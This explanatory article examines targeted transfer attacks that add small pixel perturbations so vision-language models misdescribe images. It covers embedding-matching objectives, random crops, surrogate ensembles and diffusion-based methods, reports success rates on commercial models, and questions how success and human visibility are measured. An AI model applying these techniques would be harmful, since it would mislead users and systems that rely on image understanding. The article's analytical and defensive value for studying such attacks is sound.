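# Do highly transferable adversarial perturbations work by painting a visible target?

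## Targeted transfer attacks and how their success is scored

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has slightly altered to make a computer model misread it. Early research dealt with classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Much recent work deals with vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a picture with a question and reply in ordinary text. Some of the most effective alterations contain faint shapes of the thing the model wrongly reports, so it is unclear what kind of failure, if any, this is.

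An attacker might want a vision-language model to describe a photograph of a grand piano as a horse grazing in a field. This example is invented, but published ones resemble it. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a model describes a military tank as an ambulance, and in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mistakes a monkey for a baseball player preparing to pitch.

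The piano photograph is the source image. The attacker also picks a target image, a photograph of a horse, whose content they want the model to report. The attacker then computes a perturbation, a grid of small positive and negative numbers, one for every colour value of every pixel, and adds it to the piano photograph. The model receives only the sum, not the horse photograph.

A budget, written ε, limits how much the perturbation may change each colour value in an image. Computers usually store a pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes setting ε to 16 as common practice, which lets a red value of 120 end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The largest single change is called the L∞ norm of the perturbation δ, so papers write the rule as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255.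 A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and every one may change by the full 16 levels. The rule does not restrict the pattern of the changes, and other measures of image change can rank the same perturbations differently.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that the budget keeps the altered image visually indistinguishable from the source. A limit on pixel values can't establish this claim about human eyesight.

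### Targets, and access to the model

The piano attack is targeted because it succeeds only if the model calls the piano a horse. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, such as "desk". Targeted attacks generally take more computation. Wang and colleagues' benchmark of attacks on classifiers allows 300 rounds of computation for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one.

Making a model miss the piano is also different from making it report the horse. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, adapted an existing untargeted attack to aim at a target and raised its budget from 4 to 16 levels. The share of cases in which the model's output denied that the source object was present rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the share in which it named the target stayed at about 0.5%.

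In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each input value would change the output. Companies do not release the internals of their commercial models, so the attacker computes the perturbation on open models, called surrogates, and then shows the altered image to a different model, the victim. If the victim's output also names the horse, the attack is a targeted transfer.

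Some attacks also query the victim model while building the perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy built two versions of their attack, both of which compute the perturbation on surrogates. One uses the victim's answers to decide where in the image to concentrate the changes, and it succeeded in up to 97% of cases across three commercial models. The other takes that guidance from an open model and never queries the victim before the test, so it is the only pure transfer attack of the two. It succeeded in up to 93% of cases.

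White-box access lets an attacker work with a smaller budget. At ε = 4, Zhang and colleagues completely replaced the source with the target in 38.2% of image pairs on Qwen3-VL, an open model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a transfer attack that, at the same budget, succeeded at most 20% of the time on three recent GPT models and 57% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.7. The comparison is rough at best, because the figures come from different models and the white-box figure is based on a stricter test of success.

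### Matching embeddings

The attack works through the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes a picture before the model produces any text. The encoder turns the picture into an embedding, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. These numbers describe an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Encoders in the widely used CLIP family learn from pictures paired with captions, and they tend to give pictures with similar content arrows that point in similar directions.

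Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the encoder gave the piano (0.9, 0.1) and the horse (0.2, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is about 0.35. If a perturbation moved the piano photograph's embedding to (0.4, 0.7), its similarity to the horse would rise to about 0.96. The altered piano would then be very close to the horse in this encoder's output, whatever it looked like to a person.

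The basic objective follows directly. Write x for the source image, t for the target image and f for the surrogate encoder. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that will

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an attack called M-Attack, which starts with δ at zero. At each of 300 steps, it computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the similarity, moves the value slightly in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. It compares randomly chosen crops instead of whole pictures, and averages the result over three CLIP encoders so that the perturbation does not suit only one surrogate.

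The attacker could aim at the words "a horse" instead of a photograph of one. An earlier attack, AttackVLM, tried both, and according to Li and colleagues, matching one image to another worked better than matching an image to text. Most later attacks of this kind have also used a target image.

High similarity on the surrogates does not guarantee success on the victim. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead of crops, they got the highest similarity between altered image and target, but the worst transfer. They put this down to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploited details of the surrogates that the victims do not share. The objective contains no term for what a person would see, so it neither rewards nor penalises a recognisable horse.

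### Scoring a response

The victim model now receives the altered piano photograph and a request to describe it. Researchers mostly use two scores to decide whether the answer counts as "horse", and Li and colleagues define both.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images for which the attack succeeds. The victim model describes the altered image and, separately, the target image. A language model, called the judge, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.3.

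The keyword matching rate (KMR) is the share of altered images for which the victim's description contains at least a set fraction of the target's keywords. A person writes a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake" for a child eating cake. A language model then checks which of them occur in the description, accepting near-synonyms. Papers report KMR at thresholds of 0.25 (in practice, at least one keyword), 0.5 (at least half) and 1.0 (all).

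Suppose the keywords for the horse photograph are "horse", "grazing" and "field", and the victim describes this target as "A brown horse grazing in a green field". It then describes the altered piano photograph as "A chestnut horse stands in a meadow beside a fence". The judge might give this 0.8, since the subject is the same and the scene is similar, and the attack would count towards ASR. "Horse" matches exactly and "meadow" matches "field", but nothing matches "grazing". Matching two of the three keywords gives a score of 0.67, which passes the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 but not 1.0. The table adds two other invented responses, with ratings the judge could plausibly give under the published instructions.

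| Victim's description of the altered piano | Judge's rating | Success for ASR | Keywords found | KMR at 0.25 | KMR at 0.5 | KMR at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chestnut horse stands in a meadow beside a fence | 0.8 | yes | 2 of 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| A brown cow in a field at sunset | 0.4 | yes | 1 of 3 | pass | fail | fail |
| A grand piano in an empty hall | 0.0 | no | 0 of 3 | fail | fail | fail |

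The cow example is awkward because the instructions that Li and colleagues give the judge reserve ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 for texts that share a general theme without being highly similar. A response can therefore count as a success without naming the target's main subject, and how often this happens matters for any claim that a victim "saw" the target. On 1,000 images, the ASR of M-Attack against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% at the usual threshold of 0.3 to 61.4% at 0.4, 39.9% at 0.6, 23.4% at 0.8 and 5.6% at 0.9. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 22.4% for the same attack and victim at 0.8, and only 2.1% for the newer GPT-5.4. A headline rate above 90% therefore means that most responses at least shared the target's theme, but most of them may not have described the target well.

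KMR can overstate an attack's success at its loosest threshold, 0.25. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on three current commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, AttackVLM had an ASR of only 0 to 3%, yet its KMR at this threshold was 13 to 17%. The likely reason is that the source and target images sometimes share a keyword by accident, as when both show somebody standing. A KMR of about 15% at 0.25 is therefore roughly what a failed attack gets. The same attack scored 3 to 8% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.0.

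*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents KMR as a cross-check that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. The original version is only partly independent, because GPT-4o decides whether "meadow" matches "field", although Li and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the outputs by hand. The choice of keywords seems to have a limited effect. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write keywords for 100 targets that already had human-written ones, the two sets led to the same pass or fail decision for 87 to 93% of images, depending on the threshold.

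Neither score measures whether the model still reports the piano. Zhang and colleagues point this out, and in their own test an attack succeeds only if the model names the target, confirms that it is present and denies that the source is present. At ε = 4, their white-box attack got Qwen3-VL to confirm the target in 80.6% of image pairs, but only 38.2% passed the whole test. Much of the gap comes from responses that mention both pictures, which ordinary ASR may count as full successes.

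ASR also refers to quite different quantities. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of altered images that a classifier gets wrong in any way. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which includes attacks on systems that search for images by text and text by image, uses it for the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top results. A 90% rate in that second sense does not measure how often a system mistakes an altered image for a chosen target, such as a horse.

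With those cautions, targeted transfer clearly works on recent commercial models. At ε = 16 and on 100 image pairs, Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, reached an ASR of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, only 20%, 16% and 48% of the descriptions, respectively, contained every keyword. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average ASR of 66.7% over five victims, including Claude Opus 5 and three models of the GPT-5.6 family, with 1,000 pairs each. Small differences between such figures deserve little weight, because Zhao and colleagues report 76% in one table and 58% in another for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, under what appear to be the same settings.

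### Shapes in the perturbation

Li and colleagues developed M-Attack after studying perturbations from earlier attacks that failed to transfer. The values in these perturbations were spread almost evenly over the permitted range, with no clear detail, and around 20% of the victim models' responses to the images were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack's perturbations, by contrast, contain detail from the target. In their paper on M-Attack's successor, Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the perturbations from successful attacks have clearer target-related shapes than those from failed ones, but they do not count how often this holds.

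Researchers often amplify a perturbation before they print it. Li and colleagues multiply theirs by five and also raise the sharpness and saturation. A horse that is clear in the amplified perturbation is not necessarily a visible target. A visible target is target content that a person can name from the altered image at normal contrast, without having seen the horse photograph or the amplified version.

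Two accounts could explain why perturbations with target-like shapes tend to transfer successfully. Transfer may succeed because the altered image contains a low-contrast picture of the target (the faint-picture account), or because different models respond to the same patterns in ways that people do not (the shared-vulnerability account).

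## How target shapes come to appear in perturbations

Some attacks produce a recognisable horse, even though the objective doesn't reward one, while others produce something closer to television static. The difference comes mainly from the images the surrogate receives at each step of the optimisation, because these determine which patterns remain useful.

### Matching whole images

The simplest attack always compares the surrogate's embedding of the whole altered piano photograph with its embedding of the whole horse photograph. A photograph has far more colour values than the embedding has numbers, so a vast number of pixel patterns lead to nearly the same embedding. Some of these patterns may show a faint horse, but most would look meaningless to a person.

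Tiny effects also add up. Suppose that moving one colour value by one level in the right direction raised the cosine similarity by a ten-millionth. Moving all 150,528 values by the full 16 levels would then raise it by 0.24. Effects don't add up this neatly in real encoders, but the example shows how an attacker can move an embedding a long way without drawing anything.

The surrogates in these attacks are mostly vision transformers, which cut a picture into a fixed grid of square patches. Patches 16 pixels wide divide a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 14-by-14 grid. If the altered picture is always given to the surrogate in the same position, the perturbation can come to depend on exactly where the patch borders fall. A victim model that resizes the picture or uses another patch size would then disrupt the perturbation.

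This would explain why whole-picture matching fitted the surrogates best but transferred worst. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern. For AttackVLM and AdvDiffVLM, two older attacks that aim at one fixed match, the similarity rose sharply early on and settled at an extremely high level. For the paper's own attack, it settled at a moderate level, but that attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 78.6% of cases, compared with 3.0% for AttackVLM and 13.1% for AdvDiffVLM.

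The even spread of values that Li and colleagues found in failed perturbations can't show whether a shape is present. Shuffling the pixels of a perturbation with a clear horse in it would erase the horse but leave the distribution of values unchanged. Their heat maps are better evidence because they show where the changes fall. The changes spread over the whole picture without crops but gather in certain regions with them.

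The victim models' vague answers to failed attacks are weaker support. They made up from 6% of answers for AttackVLM on GPT-4o to 76% for an attack called AnyAttack on Gemini-2.0. Li and colleagues see almost no target content in AttackVLM's perturbations and rough shapes in AnyAttack's, yet AnyAttack got more vague answers from all three models. Words like "blurry" may therefore indicate a badly drawn shape as much as a missing one.

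### Random crops and several encoders

At every step, M-Attack gives the surrogate a new random crop of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it and enlarged to full size. It usually does the same to the target. One step might match most of the piano to the horse's head and neck, and the next a different part of the piano to the whole animal.

A pattern that depends on the patch borders may help in one crop and do nothing in the next, because the borders fall elsewhere. A pattern that still moves the embedding towards the horse after being shifted and enlarged gets reinforced repeatedly. The outline of a horse plausibly has this property, because the encoder learned from photographs of horses in many positions and sizes.

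Tests with other kinds of variation support this explanation. Li and colleagues got decent results from rotating or shifting the picture, which also moves the content relative to the grid, but much lower success rates from random colour changes. Cropping the altered picture was essential, but cropping the target made only a marginal difference.

The crops also explain why target content tends to gather in the middle of the picture. A square crop covering half the area of a 224-pixel picture has sides of about 158 pixels, so it includes a central square of about 93 by 93 pixels wherever it lies. The optimisation therefore works on the centre at every step and on the corners only at some steps.

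M-Attack uses three encoders, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. When Li and colleagues plotted the perturbations from single encoders, those made with small patches had finer detail and those made with large patches had better overall structure. Using one encoder instead of three cut both success scores by about 40%.

Zhao and colleagues later used M-Attack-V2 to test pairs of surrogates that shared a patch size. Two encoders with 14-pixel patches gave an attack success rate of 94% on GPT-4o but 6% on Claude 3.7. Two encoders with 32-pixel patches gave 79% on GPT-4o and 70% on Claude 3.7. If the 14-pixel pair's attack worked on GPT-4o because the model read a faint picture in the images, Claude 3.7 almost never read that picture. The faint-picture account could explain this difference if Claude 3.7 only picks up coarse shapes, and the shared-vulnerability account could explain it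 if Claude 3.7's encoder resembles the 32-pixel surrogates. The success rates alone do not show which account is right.

FOA-Attack, another successor to M-Attack, also compares the pictures part by part. A vision transformer produces a list of numbers for each patch as well as one for the whole picture. According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, FOA-Attack groups similar patches into clusters, which for the horse photograph might roughly correspond to coat, grass and sky. It then matches the clusters of the altered picture with those of the target using optimal transport, a method for pairing up two collections so that the total difference between pairs is as small as possible. This rewards including the target's parts without explicitly requiring them to be in the same places.

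The same paper describes an extension of FOA-Attack for cases where a cluster has no good counterpart. The original method must match such a cluster with something, which can make the perturbation fit accidental similarities in one surrogate. The extension loosens that requirement for poor matches and varies the exposure and white balance so that the perturbation relies less on exact colours.

Adding the comparison of parts raised the attack success rate slightly on recent victim models. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, FOA-Attack, which adds this comparison, succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 45% on GPT-6.1 Sol, while M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on both.

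### Averaging away what is peculiar to one crop

A drawback of random crops is that they make the gradients inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from successive steps of M-Attack were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity near zero. Even with the target held fixed, the similarity between the gradients for two crops fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. The patch grid seems to be the main cause, because the gradients of ResNet-50, an older type of network without a patch grid, stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily.

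M-Attack-V2 deals with this by averaging over several crops, ten by default, before it changes the picture. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient for a crop T as

g_T = μ + ξ_T.

Here μ is the average gradient over all the crops that the attack might draw, and ξ_T is the residual, meaning whatever is peculiar to crop T. The average over K crops is then

μ + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_K) / K.

The shared part μ stays the same, while the residuals partly cancel. The table shows this with invented numbers for three colour values. A positive number means that raising that colour value would bring the picture closer to the target.

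| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part μ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient from crop 1 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Gradient from crop 2 | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| Gradient from crop 3 | +3 | −4 | +3 |
| Gradient from crop 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the four gradients | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The residual for crop 1 is (+3, +2, −3), which is more than three times as long as μ. No single crop gives a good estimate of μ, and crop 2 has the wrong sign for the first value. The average is close to μ, with a residual of (−0.25, +0.25, +0.25). The residuals in this example cancel unusually well. Averaging K uncorrelated residuals typically shrinks their length by a factor of √K, so four crops would halve it and a hundred would cut it to a tenth.

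Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on what remains:

variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄ · σ².

Here σ² is the expected squared length of one residual, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the residuals of different crops. If ρ̄ is 0, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ̄ is 0.1, ten crops are only guaranteed to cut it to 19% of its original value, and no number of crops lowers that bound below 10%. Residuals could be correlated if, for example, all the crops in a step were matched to the same odd view of the target.

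Such views are a problem in M-Attack because cropping the target changes what the attack aims for. A crop of the horse photograph might contain only grass. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target very lightly and adds two other pictures with similar content, which here would probably be other photographs of horses. This presumably favours what the pictures have in common over the details of one photograph. The attack also carries gradients forward from earlier steps, which is another form of averaging.

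With these changes, the similarity between gradients from successive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2. The simple model reproduces both figures if each residual is about 6.3 times as long as μ, which makes its squared length about 40 times as great. Two single-crop gradients then have a cosine similarity of 1/41, or about 0.02, and two ten-crop averages have a similarity of 1/5, or 0.2. The fit is rough because the steadier target also raises the similarity and μ changes as the picture changes.

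On the same numbers, the residual in a ten-crop average is still twice as long as μ, so the shared pattern has to build up over many steps. Over 300 steps, μ would grow 300-fold, but uncorrelated residuals would grow only about 17-fold. Even with one crop per step, μ would end up nearly three times as long as the accumulated residual. The real attack doesn't simply add gradients, because the budget cuts off large changes, but the calculation suggests how M-Attack can produce clear shapes even though its individual steps have little in common.

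Averaging accounts for only part of the transfer. When Zhao and colleagues went back to one crop per step, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. When they also removed the additional target pictures, it fell to 49% and 32%.

### Whether the shared part must look like the target

Zhao and colleagues' derivation does not establish that μ looks like the target, although their description of it as carrying the "target-injection signal" suggests this. Any gradient that varies from crop to crop has an average and a residual, so the algebra would hold equally well for an untrained encoder with random weights. The bound covers only how accurately the attack estimates μ, not what a person would see in it.

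A perturbation might be expected to look somewhat like its target, because the encoder learned from ordinary photographs and people can still recognise a horse after it has been moved or enlarged. A pattern that keeps its effect through such changes might well be one that people use too. But a faint brown and green tint would also survive cropping, as would a fine, hair-like texture repeated across the picture. Either might push the embedding towards "horse in a field" without a visible horse.

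The observation that successful perturbations have clearer target-related shapes has a similar weakness. In the successful cases that Zhao and colleagues show, the target images also tend to be neater, with the main object in the centre. Such a target might transfer more easily and leave a clearer shape without the shape causing the transfer.

Yao and colleagues found that the choice of target affects success. They ran M-Attack against GPT-5 with full target images, with crops showing only the main object, and with crops halfway between. The attack success rate was 73.8% for the full images, 76.2% for the halfway crops and 81.4% for the main objects alone. They attribute this to CLIP's difficulty in representing several objects at once. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare clear and unclear perturbations made for equally simple targets.

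### Putting the pattern on the source's own surfaces

Yao and colleagues give a different account of why shapes help. They propose that an altered image transfers when it matches the target on the surrogate and also remains close to the distribution of natural images. Surrogates and victims learn from similar photographs, so they should agree about natural-looking images more than about strange ones. The altered image should therefore score highly on the product

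p_F(target features | altered image) × p_D(altered image),

where p_F measures the match on the surrogate F and p_D is the probability of the image among natural images. Noise can score highly on p_F but does badly on p_D. Nobody can compute p_D directly, so their attack, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), uses a diffusion model as a substitute.

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. PSI begins by adding noise to the source image, up to 20% of the way through the model's steps. It also computes the noise terms that would let the model rebuild the source. If the attack did nothing else, removing the noise would return roughly the original picture.

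Between these steps, PSI nudges the picture towards the target on the surrogates. In the steps that follow each nudge, the diffusion model tends to smooth away changes that look out of place and keep those that could pass for real detail. The next nudge can build on the changes that remain. A mottled pattern is likely to look like noise on an empty background, but on leather it could be part of the material.

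PSI also selects which regions of the picture to change. It starts with a prominent object in the target image and gradually expands to the whole image. At each step, it draws four random regions of the altered picture and changes the one that best matches the current part of the target. This directs the changes to places where the source already resembles the target.

The result appears in a figure for which Yao and colleagues altered a picture of shoes so that a model would report giraffes, and then amplified the perturbations from four attacks. They sort them into three kinds:

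- **Non-semantic blending:** Chain-of-Attack (CoA) covers the picture with noise that has no recognisable content.
- **Semantic blending:** M-Attack adds giraffe patterns and AnyAttack adds the outline of a giraffe. Both spread their changes over the whole picture, including the background.
- **Semantic infusion:** PSI puts giraffe-like patterns on the surface of the shoes.

Yao and colleagues use these differences to help explain why some attacks transfer better than others. Across their test set, the attack success rate on GPT-5 was 9.6% for CoA, 24.5% for AnyAttack, 73.8% for M-Attack and 78.6% for PSI. CoA, which leaves only noise, did worst, as they would expect.

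AnyAttack is harder to explain. Its perturbation contains an outline of the animal, and its images differ most from their sources on LPIPS, a computed measure meant to track how different two pictures look to people. AnyAttack scores 0.478 and M-Attack scores 0.209, but AnyAttack succeeded only about a third as often. If success depended only on how obvious the picture of the target was, AnyAttack should have done better. Fine detail may matter more than a strong outline. Much of AnyAttack's LPIPS score may also come from the template-like disturbance that Li and colleagues noticed in its images, and that disturbance need not resemble the target.

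Yao and colleagues removed PSI's components one at a time and tested the results on GPT-5. Those tests cast doubt on how much natural appearance contributes.

| Version of PSI | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 78.6% |
| Without the diffusion model, at ε = 16 | 75.5% |
| With random regions instead of the best-matching ones | 71.3% |
| With one fixed match instead of the changing regions | 22.8% |

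Removing the diffusion model lowered transfer by about 3 percentage points, while going back to one fixed match lowered it by about 56. Without the diffusion model, the image quality score worsened from 22 to 51 (lower is better). The diffusion model therefore mostly affects how the altered image looks, and the changing regions account for most of the transfer. AdvDiffVLM's 13.1% is consistent with this, since it also uses a diffusion model.

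Yao and colleagues also offer more direct evidence. They scored altered images from the other attacks for naturalness and sorted them into three groups, with an average ASR of 14.7% in the lowest group, 36.2% in the middle and 52.3% in the highest. However, the score comes from a classifier attached to the surrogates and reflects how confident that classifier remains when the image is disturbed slightly. An image that closely and stably matches a giraffe on the surrogates could score highly without looking natural to anyone. The groups also mix images from different attacks, which differ in much more than naturalness.

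Yao and colleagues conclude that PSI cannot stay hidden on pictures that are mostly blank. In one failure case they show, the source image is too smooth to hide the attack, which leaves noticeable doughnut-like marks, although GPT-5 still mentions the target's Christmas tree.

### Target features without transfer

SGHA-Attack is a difficult case for the idea that more target content brings more transfer. It uses an image generator to make many pictures of the target from a written description, then picks the five that best fit the text as anchors. It matches the altered image to these anchors at several depths inside the surrogate and in the final embedding. It also matches the intermediate image features to those of the text. According to *SGHA-Attack*, this places the target's meaning deep in the structure of the image, where it can survive compression and similar processing.

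The paper reports strong results on open models. At ε = 8, its attack made BLIP-2 describe the target in 94.7% of cases, compared with 9.9% for M-Attack. On commercial models at ε = 16, adding its method to M-Attack's framework raised the success rate from 47% to 79% on GPT-4o, from 45% to 67% on Gemini-2.0 and from 7% to 26% on Claude-3.5.

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack on six newer commercial models, also at ε = 16. Its attack success rate was 1% to 4%, about the same as AttackVLM's. M-Attack reached 24% to 95% on the same models, so the newer models can't be the only reason for the drop in SGHA-Attack's success rate.

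The test was not an exact repetition. The original anchor pictures are not public, so Zhao and colleagues followed the official code's fallback and used the target image as the anchor, which removed the variety that anchors are meant to provide. They applied SGHA-Attack's objective to three CLIP encoders, and their description of the setup does not mention M-Attack's random crops, which were probably part of the earlier commercial tests. If the crops were missing, their absence may explain why the attack did not transfer as it had before. The high scores on open models fit this explanation, since several of those models use CLIP encoders or close relatives, so the perturbation does not have to transfer as far.

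The result therefore doesn't refute the original combination of methods, but it does show that matching a target's features throughout a surrogate is not enough for transfer. The word "semantic" can mislead here, because in SGHA-Attack it refers to numbers inside an encoder, while in the giraffe comparison it refers to something people can recognise in an amplified picture. An attack may achieve one without the other. It would help to know how often SGHA-Attack's perturbations contain recognisable shapes. If they often do, the faint-picture account has to explain why the victim models don't detect them.

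### What amplified figures can and cannot prove

At ε = 16, a perturbation can change a colour value by about 6% of the full range. Fivefold amplification raises this to about 31%. The display also removes the source image, which makes a faint horse easier to see than it is among the edges and reflections of the piano in the altered photograph.

One figure with a clear giraffe pattern is enough to refute the claim that effective perturbations are always meaningless noise. It also shows that the optimisation put target-like structure into the pixels. Side-by-side figures can show that two attacks distribute this structure differently.

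A figure is less reliable for ruling out a shape than for showing one. Fine noise can hide a broad, weak pattern that appears only when someone blurs or shrinks the image, and amplification strengthens the noise along with the pattern.

A few chosen examples also cannot show how common the shapes are. Authors tend to print cases that illustrate their point, and the comparison of the three kinds of pattern uses a single pair of subjects. Readers also know the target from the caption, and a blotchy pattern looks much more like a giraffe to someone who has just read the word. An estimate would need randomly chosen images, including failures, and viewers who had not been told the target.

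Even a reliable count of visible target shapes would not show whether they cause transfer. The same optimisation produces the shape and every other change in the perturbation, so the shape could appear in perturbations that transfer successfully without being what the victim model responds to.

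## What people can recognise in the altered images

To find out whether anyone can see a giraffe in an altered photograph, researchers have to ask people. Papers on these attacks tend to ask something easier, such as whether the photograph looks tampered with. Four findings often get run together. Someone looking at the altered piano photograph might:

- notice that something is off, such as a blotchy surface, without knowing what it is
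- pick "horse" from a list of possible targets
- name a horse without any list or hint
- take the horse for the main subject of the picture

The horse is a visible target only if people can name it without help. Even then, they may not take it for the subject of the image, just as people can see a dog in a cloud and know that they are looking at a cloud. Zhou and Firestone (2019) use the cloud example in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be it. The four findings are also not strictly ordered, since a faint pattern can sway someone's choice from a list even if they would have called the photograph untouched.

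### How much contrast the budget allows

Suppose the piano stands in front of a flat grey wall on which every colour value is 128. At ε = 16, a perturbation can draw a horse on the wall by raising some values to 144 and lowering others to 112. A common measure of contrast divides the difference between the lightest and darkest values by their sum:

(144 − 112) / (144 + 112) = 12.5%.

This calculation uses the stored values, but the light a screen emits is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power of 2.2, an exponent called the display's gamma. A value of 128 therefore gives about 22% of the light of a value of 255, rather than half. For small patterns on mid-grey, gamma roughly doubles the contrast that reaches the eye.

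| Change allowed | Values on the grey wall | Contrast in stored values | Contrast in emitted light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±16 | 112 to 144 | 12.5% | about 27% |
| ±8 | 120 to 136 | 6.25% | about 14% |
| ±4 | 124 to 132 | 3.1% | about 7% |
| ±2 | 126 to 130 | 1.6% | about 3% |

As a rule of thumb, people can detect plain stripes at a contrast of about 1% on a bright screen if the stripes are a favourable width. Recognising a shape usually takes more contrast than detecting stripes, but every contrast in the table is above 1%. A horse drawn on a blank wall with the full budget of 16 should be easy to see, and one drawn at ±4 might be too.

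The idea that adversarial changes are invisible comes largely from examples with much smaller perturbations. In a famous early one, a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this perturbation is smaller than one level, so an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store it. They add that people see no meaningful structure in it when it is magnified. Neither observation applies to attacks with a budget of 16 levels.

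The horse is harder to see in a real photograph than on a blank wall, because strong edges and textures make a weak pattern of similar size laid over them less visible. Vision researchers call this masking. If the white piano keys have a value of 230 and the black ones 30, their contrast in stored values is 77%, and a horse's leg drawn across them at ±16 could easily go unnoticed. Masking would also explain why the doughnut-like marks in Yao and colleagues' failure case were so noticeable.

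The horse is also unlikely to take up the whole budget. The average changes that Zhao and colleagues report for M-Attack-V2 work out at about 10 levels per colour value, which includes fine texture as well as any recognisable shape. If the outline of the horse accounted for only ±4, its contrast on the wall would be the 3.1% in the table, and the remaining changes would be scattered over it as noise. Contrast also depends on the brightness of the background. A change of ±16 has a contrast of 25% in stored values around a dark grey of 64, but only 7% around a light grey of 224.

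The same perturbation budget can make a target such as a horse obvious in one photograph but may leave nothing recognisable in another, so only experiments with people can show whether a target is visible.

### Noticing an alteration

Zhao and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, participants saw 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 untouched images in random order, and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users, but the description of the study doesn't include group sizes or viewing times.

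| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images labelled "perturbed" | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images labelled "perturbed" (false alarms) | about 2% | about 6.9% |
| All images labelled correctly | about 70% | about 60% |

At both budgets, people labelled more images correctly than the half expected from guessing, so they could detect the attack, though not reliably. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images at ε = 16 pass the human check even when people are looking for perturbations.

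That 58% depends heavily on how cautious the participants were. At ε = 16, half of the images were perturbed, but participants called only about 22% perturbed, and about 95% of those judgments were correct. They seem to have kept the label for clear cases, so some of the altered images they didn't label may still have looked slightly suspicious.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate caution from the ability to tell the images apart. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some amount of suspicion, that altered images give more on average, and that the viewer answers "perturbed" above a personal cut-off. The distance between the two averages is

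d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. At ε = 16 this gives −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85, and at ε = 8 it gives −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88. The same model predicts that people who saw an altered and a clean image side by side, and had to say which was altered, would be right about 90% of the time at ε = 16 and 73% at ε = 8.

These predictions are rough because they treat all the participants as one typical viewer, and because the false-alarm rate of 2% has a reported spread of 1.6 points. Still, an attack that people flag 42% of the time may be much easier to detect than you would guess from that number. But participants knew to look for alterations, and somebody scrolling past the photograph would probably notice less.

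The other study compared four attacks at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of those from SSA-CWA (an older attack that also uses several surrogates), 30% of M-Attack's and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

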